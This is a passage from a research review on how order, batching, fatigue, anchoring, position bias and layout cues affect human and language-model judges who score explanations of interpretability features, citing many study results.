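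In the first experiment, 240 workers each saw five circles, with two workers for each of the 120 possible orders. Every circle appeared equally often in every position, so differences between positions can't be due to the circles. Scores for the five circles were close together at the start of the sequence and spread out towards the end. The two smallest circles got lower scores when they came later, and the largest got somewhat higher scores. Workers seem to have rated cautiously until they knew the range of sizes.

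If people rate explanations of features in the same way, they would rate a very good explanation too low when it comes first, and a very bad one too high. The average rating could stay the same throughout the session, so to detect the effect a tester would have to check whether ratings became more spread out, not just whether they drifted up or down.

Wang and Pananjady then showed 50 workers ten circles, of which the last five were always large. Half the workers saw five small circles first, and they gave the last five an average score of 8.99 out of 10. The other half saw the same five large circles twice, and they gave them an average of only 6.78 the second time. The instructions asked for scores relative to the whole set, so lower scores were appropriate for workers who saw only large circles. The experiment shows how readily people take their standard from earlier items, but the effect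 might be much smaller if they had a fixed standard to apply.

Drift of this kind can be a sensible response to not knowing what comes next. In the simplest version of Wang and Pananjady's model, an item that ranks r-th from the bottom among the t items seen so far gets a score of r / (t + 1). The first item gets 1/2 because there is nothing to compare it with. If the items come in random order, this rule minimises expected squared error among all rules based on what the judge has seen so far.

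The same rule can put two items in the wrong order. Suppose the smallest of five circles comes first, then the three largest, then the second smallest. The smallest gets 1/2. The second smallest ranks second from the bottom of five, so it gets 2/6, which is lower even though the circle is larger.

Wang and Pananjady showed this sequence to 50 workers and asked them at the end whether the first or the last circle had ranked higher. Of the 25 who remembered correctly, 16 had given scores that ranked the two circles the wrong way round. So a person may know that one explanation was better than another and still have rated it lower.

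The best evidence for tasks with yes-or-no answers comes from Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn's *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (2017). They reanalysed existing sets of labels to test whether a worker's answer depended on their previous one, after controlling for the experts' answer and the worker's general leaning towards yes or no.

In two sets, giving a label once made workers less likely to give it again, among those who agreed with the experts at least 60% of the time. One task asked whether one sentence followed from another, and the other asked which of two events happened first. The fitted effect is fairly large on the event task. If a worker would choose a label 50% of the time after choosing the opposite one, they would choose it only about 36% of the time after just choosing it. On the sentence task, the corresponding figure is about 46%. Either avoiding streaks or contrast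 between neighbouring items would produce this pattern, and Mathur and colleagues couldn't tell which was responsible.

People who do detection or fuzzing by hand could easily show the same tendency, since both tests consist of yes-or-no questions. In the intruder task, a judge might avoid picking passage 3 twice in a row. This doesn't affect accuracy if the judge is guessing, because all five passages are equally likely to be the intruder. It lowers accuracy only when the judge has some reason to pick passage 3 but picks another passage instead. The effect on intruder scores is therefore probably small, and largest for latents that people partly understand.

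Mathur and colleagues found the opposite tendency among workers who rated 100 machine-translated sentences in a row on a 100-point slider. A good translation slightly raised the score of the next one. Among the most reliable workers, an increase of one standard deviation in the previous score went with an increase of only 0.03 in the current one. The effect shrank with experience, from 0.044 in the first third of the sentences to 0.015 in the last.

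A cruder comparison gave a larger figure. Sentences scored 0.18 standard deviations higher after a good translation than after a bad one. When Mathur and colleagues averaged the scores of 15 workers, the gap was still 0.12, because all the workers had seen the sentences in the same order and so shared a bias. Some of this gap may come from real differences between the sentences, which the comparison didn't adjust for. Even so, adding judges to a human baseline doesn't remove a bias that they all share.

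Mathur and colleagues found no reliable effect of recent items when people rated news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were. They suggest this is because six other ratings came between one rating of, say, anger and the next. If so, the effect fades quickly, unlike memory of a theme.

In an interview, one of the Estonian raters described a contrast effect. After several subjective texts in a row, they felt that they had started looking for signs of objectivity and had scored the next texts lower than they otherwise would have. Gailit and colleagues didn't test this impression against the scores. If it is right, it could explain some of the disagreement between raters, because each rater saw the texts in a different random order.

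### Fatigue

A tired judge is more likely to guess. Suppose a person normally finds the intruder for one latent 80% of the time, and a guess is right 20% of the time. If they start guessing on one trial in ten, their accuracy on that latent falls to 74%. Their accuracy on a latent that already scored 20% would not change. Fatigue therefore shrinks the differences between latents as well as lowering the average.

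In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) examined whether labels from 908 people in the United States changed over a session. Each person labelled up to 50 tweets for hate speech and for offensive language. The tweets were in random order, so the share of positive labels should have been roughly the same at every position, but it fell as the session went on. The fiftieth tweet was about 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labelled as hate speech, and about 4.5 points less likely to be labelled as offensive language.

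The evidence for this decline is weaker than it looks. Beck and colleagues' 44,550 labels cover only 3,000 tweets, and everyone who judged a tweet saw it in the same position. If the tweets in late positions were slightly milder, the labels would decline even if people judged the same way throughout. The reported standard errors are about the size one would get by treating every label as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

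Beck and colleagues suspect fatigue or boredom, but say they can't determine the cause from their data. A rough check is possible because some people judged all their tweets for one label and then went through the same tweets again for the other. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), who collected the labels, report in *Annotation Sensitivity* that people marked 59.0% of tweets as offensive when that question came in the first pass and 54.4% when it came in the second. For hate speech, the figures were 33.5% and 31.8%. People gave fewer positive labels in the second pass for both questions, as one would expect if they were tired.

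The trends within the second pass are less consistent. Hate-speech labels fell by about 6 points over the 50 tweets, while offensive-language labels barely changed. If people were simply getting more tired with every tweet, both should have fallen. Judging the tweets for something else first may also have changed how people saw them.

Some of the fatigue in these studies may come from the material. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), one worker said they could keep going on other tasks, but had to leave the computer about every 30 minutes when labelling hate speech because it was exhausting. Passages about flour and football coaches are less upsetting, but judging hundreds of them could still be boring.

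A judge can also give fewer positive labels without becoming less accurate. Someone who becomes more reluctant to say "yes" in a detection test will miss more activating passages but make fewer false alarms, so a tester would need to count both kinds of error to know whether the judge had got worse. In the intruder task the judge must always pick a passage, so this reluctance can't affect the results and any fatigue should directly lower accuracy.

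### When people judge a model's explanations

The order-effect study in this section that is closest to interpretability research found that order made little difference. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, tested 713 people in two experiments. Participants saw blurred photographs, each with a box that supposedly showed where an image classifier had found a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to the right place. The classifier was fictitious, so the researchers could decide when it made mistakes.

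Earlier research had given reason to expect a sizeable effect. In 2021, Nourani and colleagues reported that people who first saw a system's mistakes came to distrust it, while those who first saw its successes relied on it too much. Pesenti and colleagues considered that study too different from normal use because participants chose what to inspect and couldn't correct the system.

In the first experiment, 359 people judged the same 40 images, and the box was right on 60% of them. For one group, 40% of the boxes were right in the first half and 80% in the second. Another group had the reverse, and a third had 60% throughout. Average accuracy, measured by how much of the face a person's final box covered, was 0.76, 0.76 and 0.75 for the three groups.

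Order had its clearest effect on difficult images with a wrong box. People who had seen most of the mistakes early kept less of the wrong box (an average overlap of 0.19) than the other two groups (0.24 each). Seeing the classifier fail early seems to have made them slightly more sceptical when they were unsure. But all three groups reported almost the same trust in it, with ratings of 3.06 to 3.13 on a seven-point scale.

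The second experiment tested whether an impression carried over from one session to the next. Another 354 people judged 40 images from a classifier that was right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time. After a supposed update to the classifier, they all judged the same 40 new images in the same order. The classifier's accuracy in the first session did not significantly affect how much they agreed with it in the second, or how much they said they trusted it. It had a small effect on their own accuracy, of one or two points on images with a wrong box, but Pesenti and colleagues warn that this may be noise.

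This is good evidence that order effects can be minor even in experiments designed to produce them. The experiments were much larger than most human baselines for features, and they measured what people did as well as what they said. If the same holds for feature tests, order effects may matter little in sessions of about 40 trials that never repeat a feature.

The result is less reassuring for tests that return to the same latent. In Pesenti and colleagues' experiments, the face was in a new place in every photograph, so remembering one image did not help with the next. People could carry over only some practice, some tiredness and a general impression of the classifier. In the intruder task, however, a person who works out what a latent responds to can use that knowledge whenever the latent appears again.

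## Does a language-model judge start afresh on every item?

A language-model judge starts afresh if each item gets its own call, but not if several items share a prompt. In a shared prompt, the model reads all the items before it answers, and the other items and its earlier verdicts can affect each new verdict. Many feature tests use shared prompts because they cost less.

The measurements in this section come from models that judged social-media comments, school answers, search results and other texts. None of these studies used a feature test, so applying their results to features takes some inference.

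### Why a separate call carries nothing over

A language model answers a question using only its weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and the text in its context. Answering doesn't change the weights, so earlier trials can affect the answer only if the context includes them. A tester can include them on purpose to give the model the kind of memory a person has.

Many services store the processed form of a prompt's opening text, called a cached prefix, to avoid recomputing it on the next call. Caching doesn't carry anything from one item to another as long as the prefix contains only the instructions.

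A model can give biased answers even in a fresh context, because it may have a position bias and worked examples in the instructions can influence it. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites earlier evidence that models favour the labels that appear most often or last in the worked examples. If every call contains the same examples, this bias doesn't depend on earlier trials.

The same prompt can also get different answers for reasons unrelated to memory. Computers often process several prompts at once, which slightly changes how they round numbers. When Xie and Alanwar ran the same prompts one at a time, 0.5 to 2.1% of decisions changed on their two harder tasks.

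### How items in a shared prompt affect each other

A model writes its reply from left to right, and each word can depend on everything before it. For a batch of k items with texts x and verdicts y₁ to y_k, the probability of the whole reply is

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_k | x, y₁, …, y_{k−1})

Every term contains x, which stands for all the texts together. So even the first verdict can depend on the text of the last item, and the last verdict can also depend on every earlier verdict.

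Suppose the five passages from the invented intruder trial were given to a judge as a detection batch. By the time the judge reached the passage about the man who quit the bank to open a bakery, it would have answered "no" to the one about flour and water. Since both passages touch on baking, the first "no" might make a second more likely. If the bakery passage were sent in a separate call, the judge would see only that passage.

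Feature pipelines give the judge passages in batches, from five in the work of Paulo and colleagues to 14 in *SAEBench* and 15 in *C²R*. In *SAEBench*, by Karvonen and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini judges a shuffled batch of ten random passages, the latent's two strongest examples, and two passages sampled to favour strong activations.

Shuffling stops the activating passages from always appearing in the same positions in the prompt. It doesn't make the verdicts independent, because the judge still sees each passage alongside others and gives most of its verdicts after it has already given others.

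### How many verdicts change in a new batch

Xie and Alanwar measured how much a verdict depends on the rest of the batch, using three tasks with 2,000 items each. In the harm task, the model rated social-media comments on a five-level scale, and a rating at or above the level for personal insults counted as harmful. In the grading task, it marked short science answers as incorrect, partially correct or correct. In the third task, it read the text of a customer's review and guessed how many stars the customer had given.

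The models judged every item alone and in three sets of random batches, with 25 items per batch. The five main models were Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma-4-E4B, Granite-3.3-8B and GLM-4-9B, which have roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters. Four larger ones, Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B, Gemma-4-31B and GLM-4-32B, did only the harm and grading tasks.

One student correctly wrote that an organism's optimum condition lies within its range of tolerance. Qwen3-4B marked this answer correct when grading it on its own, partially correct in two of the three random batches, and correct in the third. It gave each verdict a probability of at least 0.85, so a tester could not have detected the inconsistency from confidence alone.

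Some verdicts change after almost any edit to a prompt. To allow for this, Xie and Alanwar also renamed the item labels, from c0 to m0 for example, and reworded the instructions while keeping the batches the same. On harm and grading, the more disruptive of these edits changed 4.2 to 8.4% of the main models' decisions. New random batches changed considerably more:

| Models | Task | Decisions changed by a new batch | Excess over trivial edits |
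|---|---|---|---|
| Five with 4–9 billion parameters | Harm and grading | 11–22% | 6.5–13.3 points |
| Four with 14–32 billion parameters | Harm and grading | 6–15% | 4.2–9.1 points |
| Five with 4–9 billion parameters | Star ratings | 2.9–3.9% | 1.4–2.0 points |

In the star task, a change counted only if the rating moved between three stars or fewer and four stars or more. The written rating changed for 16 to 21% of reviews, but most of these changes were between neighbouring ratings on the same side of that cutoff.

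The prompts for grading and star ratings told the model to judge each item on its own, but this evidently didn't make its judgements independent. Smaller batches helped only a little. With five items in a prompt, which is closer to what many feature tests use, 9 to 16% of harm and grading decisions differed from those the model made when it saw each item alone. With 50 items, the range was 12 to 23%.

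Larger models did somewhat better overall, but not on every task. On the harm task, batching changed 12% of Qwen3-14B's single-item decisions and 17% of Qwen3-32B's. Xie and Alanwar had earlier seen the effect in a closed model that moderates Chinese video comments. Putting 16 comments in a request changed 9.2% of its decisions on one test set and 10.7% on another, while repeating identical batches changed fewer than 2%. None of these systems is a current frontier model, and a stronger judge may be less sensitive to batching.

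### Why accuracy hardly moves

A tester who checked only accuracy would probably have missed these effects. Xie and Alanwar measured accuracy with AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a random positive item above a random negative one, counting ties as half. For the five main models, judging in batches changed AUROC by between −0.033 and +0.010 on harm and grading.

Accuracy can stay the same because a new batch corrects some errors while introducing others. If e_A and e_B are the shares of wrong decisions in two sets of batches, and e_AB is the share of items that are wrong in both, then

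share of decisions that differ = e_A + e_B − 2 × e_AB

Suppose a judge rates the same 100 passages twice and gets 25 wrong each time, 15 of them in both runs. Its accuracy is 75% in both runs, but 20 verdicts have changed, because it got 10 passages wrong only in the first run and 10 only in the second.

In a feature test, changes like these could largely cancel out in an average over thousands of latents, but they matter more for a single latent's score, which may be based on only 14 or 15 verdicts.

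AUROC also does not reflect changes in the judge's threshold for answering yes. When Gemma-4 judged comments in batches rather than alone, the share it marked as harmful fell from 49% to 31%, while its AUROC rose slightly. Granite's share fell from 59% to 43%. A detection score depends on yes-or-no answers, so a shift of this size could change the score even if the judge ranked the passages just as well.

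Xie and Alanwar recommend reporting how many decisions differ between two random sets of batches, and how many differ from those made when judging one item at a time. Neither check needs human labels, so testers could easily add both to a feature pipeline.

### Order, slot and neighbours

A new random batch changes three things for an item: its slot (its place in the list), which other items share the prompt, and the order of those items. Xie and Alanwar separated these by changing only some of them at a time. Averaged over the five main models and the two harder tasks, their results are:

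| What changes | What stays the same | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the other items | Slot and neighbours | 10.8% |
| Order and slot | Neighbours | 13.6% |
| Order and neighbours | Slot | 13.1% |
| Order, slot and neighbours | Nothing | 14.8% |

Changing everything flips 14.8% of decisions. Keeping the same neighbours lowers this to 13.6%, so the choice of neighbours accounts for 1.2 points by itself. Keeping the same slot lowers it to 13.1%, so the slot accounts for 1.7 points. Reordering the other items accounts for 10.8 points, nearly three quarters of the total. The remaining 1.1 points arise because the effect of a slot depends on which neighbours the item has.

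So most of the change comes from order, and a judge can give different verdicts on the same batch of passages after a shuffle. The figure for order is less certain than the others, because Xie and Alanwar kept the slot fixed for only five items in each batch and weighted the results to represent all 25.

A verdict flips only when the model's underlying score crosses the line between yes and no, so counting flips misses shifts that don't cross it. Xie and Alanwar therefore also estimated how much the underlying scores vary. By this measure, the choice of neighbours matters more, accounting for 11 to 22% of the difference between two random batches in their most precise experiment.

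Small shifts in these scores can flip many yes-or-no verdicts, even when they barely change a correlation or an AUROC. If the scores are normally distributed, the share of verdicts that flip grows roughly with the square root of the variance that the batch contributes. When half of all items are positive, the batch flips 4.5% of verdicts if it contributes 1% of the variance, and 14.4% if it contributes 10%.

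### Why voting leaves part of the effect

Shuffling the batch several times and taking a majority vote removed fewer than half of the flips when Xie and Alanwar tested it with the five main models on harm and grading. The models judged each item in two batches with different neighbours, and Xie and Alanwar compared the two majority votes. With five orders per batch, 60 to 69% of the original flips remained, and with nine orders, 52 to 60% remained.

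Shuffling a batch can't remove the effect of the other passages in it, because they stay the same in every vote. Suppose a borderline passage gets a "yes" in 45% of the possible orders of batch A and 55% of those of batch B. With enough votes, the majority will almost always be "no" in A and "yes" in B, so more voting makes each result more stable without making the two batches agree.

Majority votes are also inefficient because they ignore how close each verdict was. Xie and Alanwar estimate that 42 to 45% of the flips would remain after nine votes, even if neighbours had no effect of their own.

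A tester can instead place the item in a new random batch for each vote. This averages out the differences between batches, but the majority verdict can still differ from the one the model gives when it sees the item alone. The verdict from a single random batch differed from the single-item verdict on 10.9 to 19.8% of items, and the majority verdict from 15 random batches still differed on 8.4 to 17.8%.

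The advantage of judging each passage in a separate call is that the verdict can't depend on which other passages the tester drew. The single-item verdict isn't always better, though. When it differed from the majority verdict of 15 batches, the majority matched the human label more than half the time in 4 of the 10 combinations of model and task.

### The two routes through which a batch acts

Xie and Alanwar tested how the rest of a batch affects the verdict on an item. They stopped the main models just before the verdict on a chosen item, edited part of the preceding text, and then read off the probability of each possible verdict. They did this for 200 items per task, placing them in the middle of a batch and, separately, at the end.

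On harm and grading, replacing only the earlier verdicts with verdicts from another batch changed 7 to 23% of decisions, and replacing only the neighbours' texts changed 9 to 26%. Replacing both changed 9 to 22%, so the two effects overlap rather than add up.

Some of these changes may come from a mismatch between the texts and the swapped verdicts, which belonged to other texts. But the content of the verdicts also matters. Lowering every earlier verdict by one level, where a lower level existed, changed 8 to 54% of decisions. Replacing the earlier verdicts with those the model gave when it judged the same neighbours alone changed only 2 to 12%.

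Xie and Alanwar found that reordering an item's neighbours changed 4.0% of decisions when the item was in the first slot, where no verdicts precede it, compared with 9.9 to 11.8% in the other slots they tested. The neighbouring texts therefore have some effect even without earlier verdicts, although part of the 4.0% may be rounding noise. Those texts could still influence the answer if a tester asked for one verdict per call but left all the passages in the prompt.

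### When earlier items set the standard

Xie and Alanwar's random batches show how often verdicts change, but not which kinds of neighbouring items raise or lower them. Chen, Liu and colleagues tested this in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024), using search results that human assessors had already scored for relevance from 0 to 3. Each batch began with four or eight passages that had all scored 0 or all scored 3, followed by four or eight that had all scored 2. The passages that had scored 2 were the same whether the batch began with 0s or 3s.

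GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B gave later passages lower scores when the earlier ones were highly relevant than when they were irrelevant. Earlier research had found this contrast effect, which the study calls threshold priming, in human assessors. With four earlier and four later passages, GPT-4 showed a significant effect on 9 of the 10 search topics.

Llama 2 70B was less consistent. It showed the same contrast in the shortest batches, but no significant difference when eight passages followed the first four. When eight passages followed the first eight, it scored the later ones slightly higher after relevant passages, though the evidence for this reversal is weak (p = 0.049). The direction of the effect can depend on the model and the batch size, so a tester can't correct for it by adding a fixed amount to the scores.

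These batches were deliberately extreme, since every opening passage had the same score. A shuffled *SAEBench* prompt will rarely be so uniform, but it could still begin with the two strongest examples of a latent. If contrast works the same way there, a weakly activating passage might look like a poor match after those two examples but a good match after several random passages.

In a follow-up, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the effect by telling models to adopt a personality. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 on 49 search topics, with eight combinations of batch length and passage relevance. A highly open personality narrowed the gap between the two versions of a batch in all eight combinations for the larger Llama model, but in only two for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A personality low in neuroticism narrowed the gap in six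 of the eight for every model.

This is weak support for using personality prompts. A prompt that made no difference would reduce the gap about half the time by chance, and counting successes doesn't show how much the gap shrank. Chen and colleagues also didn't measure whether the scores stayed accurate, which matters because a judge that uselessly gave every passage the same score would show no priming.

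### Earlier scores left in the context

A prompt with only one item to judge can still contain an old score. This happens when a system revises a text and sends it back to the judge with a record of its earlier score. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested how such a record affects the new score.

Eight models scored 20 fixed texts many times on a scale from 0 to 5. One version of the prompt included a note that the text was a revision, with a score for an earlier attempt. That earlier score was a random number below 4, so it contained no information about quality.

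The note lowered the average score for seven of the eight models:

| Model | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 (could be zero) |

The size of the old score may matter less than its presence. When GPT-4.1 judged one piece of creative writing, its average score fell from 5.00 with no note to 4.36 with an old score, and it made almost no difference whether that old score was 1.0 or 3.9. Calling the text a revision without giving a score lowered the average to 4.80, so the old score wasn't the only cause of the drop.

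Seeing an old label can also make a judge less likely to correct a mistake. GPT-4.1 re-examined 222 business messages that an earlier classifier had labelled wrongly. It found the right label for 21.6% of them when it didn't see the old label and 11.3% when it did.

Warning the model to ignore the old record gave mixed results. On a separate set of messages that the classifier had labelled correctly, a wrong label in the record lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by 7.8 points, and the warning eliminated this drop. On the one numerical task where Kapetanovic and colleagues tried the warning, it didn't reduce the bias. Leaving old scores out of the prompt is therefore safer.

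These old scores were for an earlier attempt at the same text, so this isn't carry-over between different items. In interpretability work, the nearest equivalent would be a pipeline that rewrites a poor explanation and has a judge score it again. If the prompt still contains the old score, the judge might score the new explanation too low.

### Whether separate calls are more accurate, and what they cost

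In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had two language models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B, check answers to medical and scientific questions against a list of criteria. They compared giving the judge one criterion per call with giving it all the criteria for an answer at once.

Batching lowered accuracy in seven of the eight settings. It also made judges less consistent when they repeated a judgement, again in seven of eight. With batches, the smaller judge more often marked criteria as met, especially those in the early and middle parts of the list. GPT-OSS-20B's judgements changed much less.

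The correct answers in this comparison came from a majority vote of three stronger models rather than from people, so "accuracy" here means agreement with those models. The batches were also arranged the opposite way from those in feature tests. Each prompt had one text and several criteria, whereas a detection prompt has one explanation and several passages.

The usual argument for batches is cost, but cached prefixes weaken it. Paulo and colleagues estimate that detection on 100 passages takes 17,000 input tokens, of which 11,900 are repeated text that a service could cache. With five passages per prompt, this works out at about 595 repeated tokens for each prompt and 51 for each passage. A rough comparison, ignoring the cost of output, looks like this:

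| Setup for 100 passages | Cost without caching | Cost if cached tokens are 90% cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Five passages per prompt | 17,000 tokens | About 6,300 full-price tokens |
| One passage per prompt | About 64,600 tokens | About 11,100 full-price tokens |

With caching, separate calls would cost nearly twice as much as batches, but less than batches without caching. Some services cache a prefix only if it meets a minimum length, which ranges from 512 to 4,096 tokens, so a prefix of 595 tokens would be too short for many of them. The instructions must also come before the passage, because a cache can reuse only the text that prompts share at the start.

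### Which features are probably most exposed

The difference between star ratings and the two harder tasks suggests that a shared prompt would most affect judgements of features that are hard to judge, though none of these studies tested features. Customers usually make it fairly clear whether they liked a restaurant, so a small influence from the rest of the batch rarely changes the decision. It is often less clear whether a comment is an insult or whether an answer is only partially correct.

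If features follow the same pattern, verdicts on a latent that activates on the names of weekdays would depend fairly little on the rest of the batch. With an explanation such as "verbs for leaving a job", most passages are easy to judge, but a few are doubtful, such as one about an employee who is moving to another department. Paulo and colleagues give a much looser example, which covers words for directional movement or change, "often indicating a return, reversal, or shift in position, state, or context". Many passages could arguably fit that description, so verdicts on them would probably depend more on the rest of the batch.

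Other passages in a shared prompt probably affect judgements of weakly activating passages more than judgements of strongly activating ones. Paulo and colleagues found that judges classify passages from the lower activation deciles less accurately, presumably because these passages fit the explanation less well. If judges also change their verdicts on these passages more often, a shared prompt would make a latent's score least reliable in the activation range that is already hardest to interpret.

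A judge's confidence would only partly identify the verdicts that might change with the batch. On harm and grading, the main models' verdicts differed between two random batches in 14 to 38% of the cases where they were unsure when judging the item alone, and in 6 to 21% of the cases where they were sure.

For latents with no recognisable pattern, verdicts might change often, but the average score would stay close to chance. Changed verdicts matter more for latents with middling scores, because a few could move a latent across a cut-off for interpretability.

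Feature batches also differ from Xie and Alanwar's in that their activating passages share the pattern being tested, which could raise scores. Xie and Alanwar's comments and reviews were mostly unrelated to each other. Suppose the explanation is only "text about work", and four passages in a fuzzing prompt have marks on "resigned", "quit", "stepped down" and "retired". If the fifth has a mark on "bank", the judge could reject it by comparing the marks, even though the explanation doesn't rule it out. The test would then partly measure how easy the pattern is to spot, as an intruder task does, and a poor explanation could score well because of it. If this happens often, latents with a clear pattern but a vague explanation should score lower when each passage gets its own call.

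## Can the layout of a single trial bias or reveal the answer?

The layout of a trial can affect the score in two ways. The judge may favour an option because of its place in the list, which is called position bias. The trial may also contain a layout cue, a pattern in how the tester built the trials that gives the answer away, such as always putting the intruder first. A judge who picks up the cue can score well without understanding the feature.

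Position bias comes from the judge, so a different judge may not have it, but any judge could use a layout cue until the tester removes it from the test material.

### A judge who favours the first slot

Suppose a judge knows the answer in half of the intruder trials and picks passage 1 in the rest. The judge's accuracy then depends on where the tester puts the intruder:

| Intruder's slot | Correct because the judge knew | Correct because the judge picked slot 1 | Accuracy |
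|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50% | 10% | 60% |
| Always slot 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Never slot 1 | 50% | 0% | 50% |

More generally, if the judge knows the answer in a share k of trials, and the favourite slot holds the intruder in a share s of the others, then

accuracy = k + (1 − k) × s

With random slots, s averages 0.2, so the biased judge does as well on average as one who spreads guesses evenly. In a short test, s can still be far from 0.2 by chance. In 12 trials on one latent, slot 1 might hold the intruder five times or not at all. Giving the judge the same 12 trials again would repeat the error rather than average it out.

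Putting the intruder in some slots more often than others also creates a layout cue. If the intruder is never in slot 1, a judge who notices this can guess among the other four slots and reach 62.5%. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, note that RewardBench, a benchmark for AI judges, listed the correct answer first in every pair. A judge who always picked the first answer would have got a perfect score, so they randomised the order before using the benchmark.

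Randomising the order of the passages doesn't restore the accuracy lost when position bias overrides real evidence. For example, a judge who half suspects passage 4, the right answer, may still choose passage 1 because it comes first.

### How strong position bias is

Jedryszek and Crook measured the effect of position in an intruder task, using their protein model. The judge's accuracy was 0.28 when the intruder came first and 0.40 when it came last. They placed intruders at random, so the effect couldn't systematically favour particular latents. The judge may have been biased towards the last option, or it may have recognised an intruder more easily after the other four examples. The positions of its wrong answers would help distinguish these explanations.

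Most other measurements come from multiple-choice exams. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, found that 20 models of that time favoured certain options, mainly because they preferred labels such as "A". It is hard to distinguish a preference for a label from a preference for a position. In *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025), some models avoided option D, but the cause could be either the letter or its place at the end of the list. The numbered passages in an intruder trial create the same ambiguity.

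Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, gave eight newer models about 14,000 exam questions four times, with the correct answer always at A, then always at B, C and D. The table shows the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions, in percentage points, for five of the models with their built-in reasoning modes off:

| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer, five worked examples | Step-by-step answer | Step-by-step answer, five worked examples |
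|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Larger models were generally less biased, though not in every setting. When the prompt had no worked examples, asking for step-by-step reasoning narrowed the gap for six of the eight models. DeepSeek-V3.2 was one of the two exceptions, but it was less biased in its thinking mode, where it writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering, than in its standard mode.

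Worked examples widened the gap for three models when they answered directly. Li and colleagues suggest that the correct answers in these examples may be unevenly spread over the labels. Paulo and Belrose put worked examples in every prompt for the intruder task. If the intruder in those examples were usually passage 2, a model might be biased towards passage 2 in every trial, even if each trial starts in a fresh context.

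A test in English may also miss a bias that appears in other languages. When GPT-5.2 answered step by step, its gap was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese, so its judgements of latents that activate on Chinese text might need a separate check.

Models differ in how much the order of two answers affects their pairwise judgements. Norman and colleagues showed 21 models pairs of chatbot answers in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half. The difference was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. They switched off built-in reasoning where models had it, so some might be less biased in ordinary use.

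A tester has to change the order of the options to find position bias, because repeating a trial in the same order won't reveal it. Qwen 3 8B was the most biased of the 21 models, but its reliability across repeated runs was 0.992 out of 1.

Position seems to matter more when the choice is hard. Across the 16 models that Norman and colleagues tested on two benchmarks, swapping the order of the answers changed a median of 9% of verdicts on the easier benchmark and 17% on the harder one, although Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed fewer verdicts on the harder one. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also reports that position bias is strongest when the two options are close in quality. If the same is true in feature tests, the bias would lower scores most for latents that the judge only partly understands.

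A model's position bias can reverse between tasks, so testers can't measure it on one task and subtract it on another. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first response on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used different texts, swapping the order of the options changed the same model's verdict in 329 cases, and in 273 of those it picked the second option both times.

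Averaging across questions can also hide position effects. GPT-4.1-mini, the other judge in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had no clear overall preference, favouring the first response on 17 of 29 questions. But 24 of the 29 showed a significant position effect when tested individually, so effects in opposite directions partly cancelled out.

It is less clear how much position affects people in feature tests. Paulo and Belrose don't report which slots their human judges chose, or how they assigned the intruder's slot. A person may stop reading at the first passage that looks odd, which would favour the early slots. If the intruder's slot was random, always picking the same slot would give 20% accuracy, so that habit alone couldn't explain the 65% human accuracy.

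### Cues in stored fuzzing tests

Shuffling the options does not remove any cues inside the passages. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for such cues in public interpretability data by writing simple rules that ignored both the explanation and the words of the passage. If such a rule scores well, a judge's high score on the same items is weak evidence that the explanation is good.

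The main data came from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes language-model features with explanations and test results. Chen took 500 random latents from an autoencoder for GPT-2 small and 1,001 stored fuzzing runs, almost all judged by Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B. A typical run has 20 activating passages with activating tokens marked and 5 non-activating passages with random tokens marked.

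The pipeline cut each activating passage to 17 tokens around the latent's strongest activation. As a result, 91.3% of activating passages had their peak on the ninth token, the centre. Chen's first rule answered "yes" whenever the centre token was marked.

The rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the model judges on the same items. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on activating passages and on non-activating ones. A judge that answered "yes" to all 25 passages would be right on 80% of them but have a balanced accuracy of only 0.5.

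The result depends partly on reconstructed marks. The stored runs include the passages and verdicts but not the marks, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the pipeline's code and had to infer which version of the code produced the runs.

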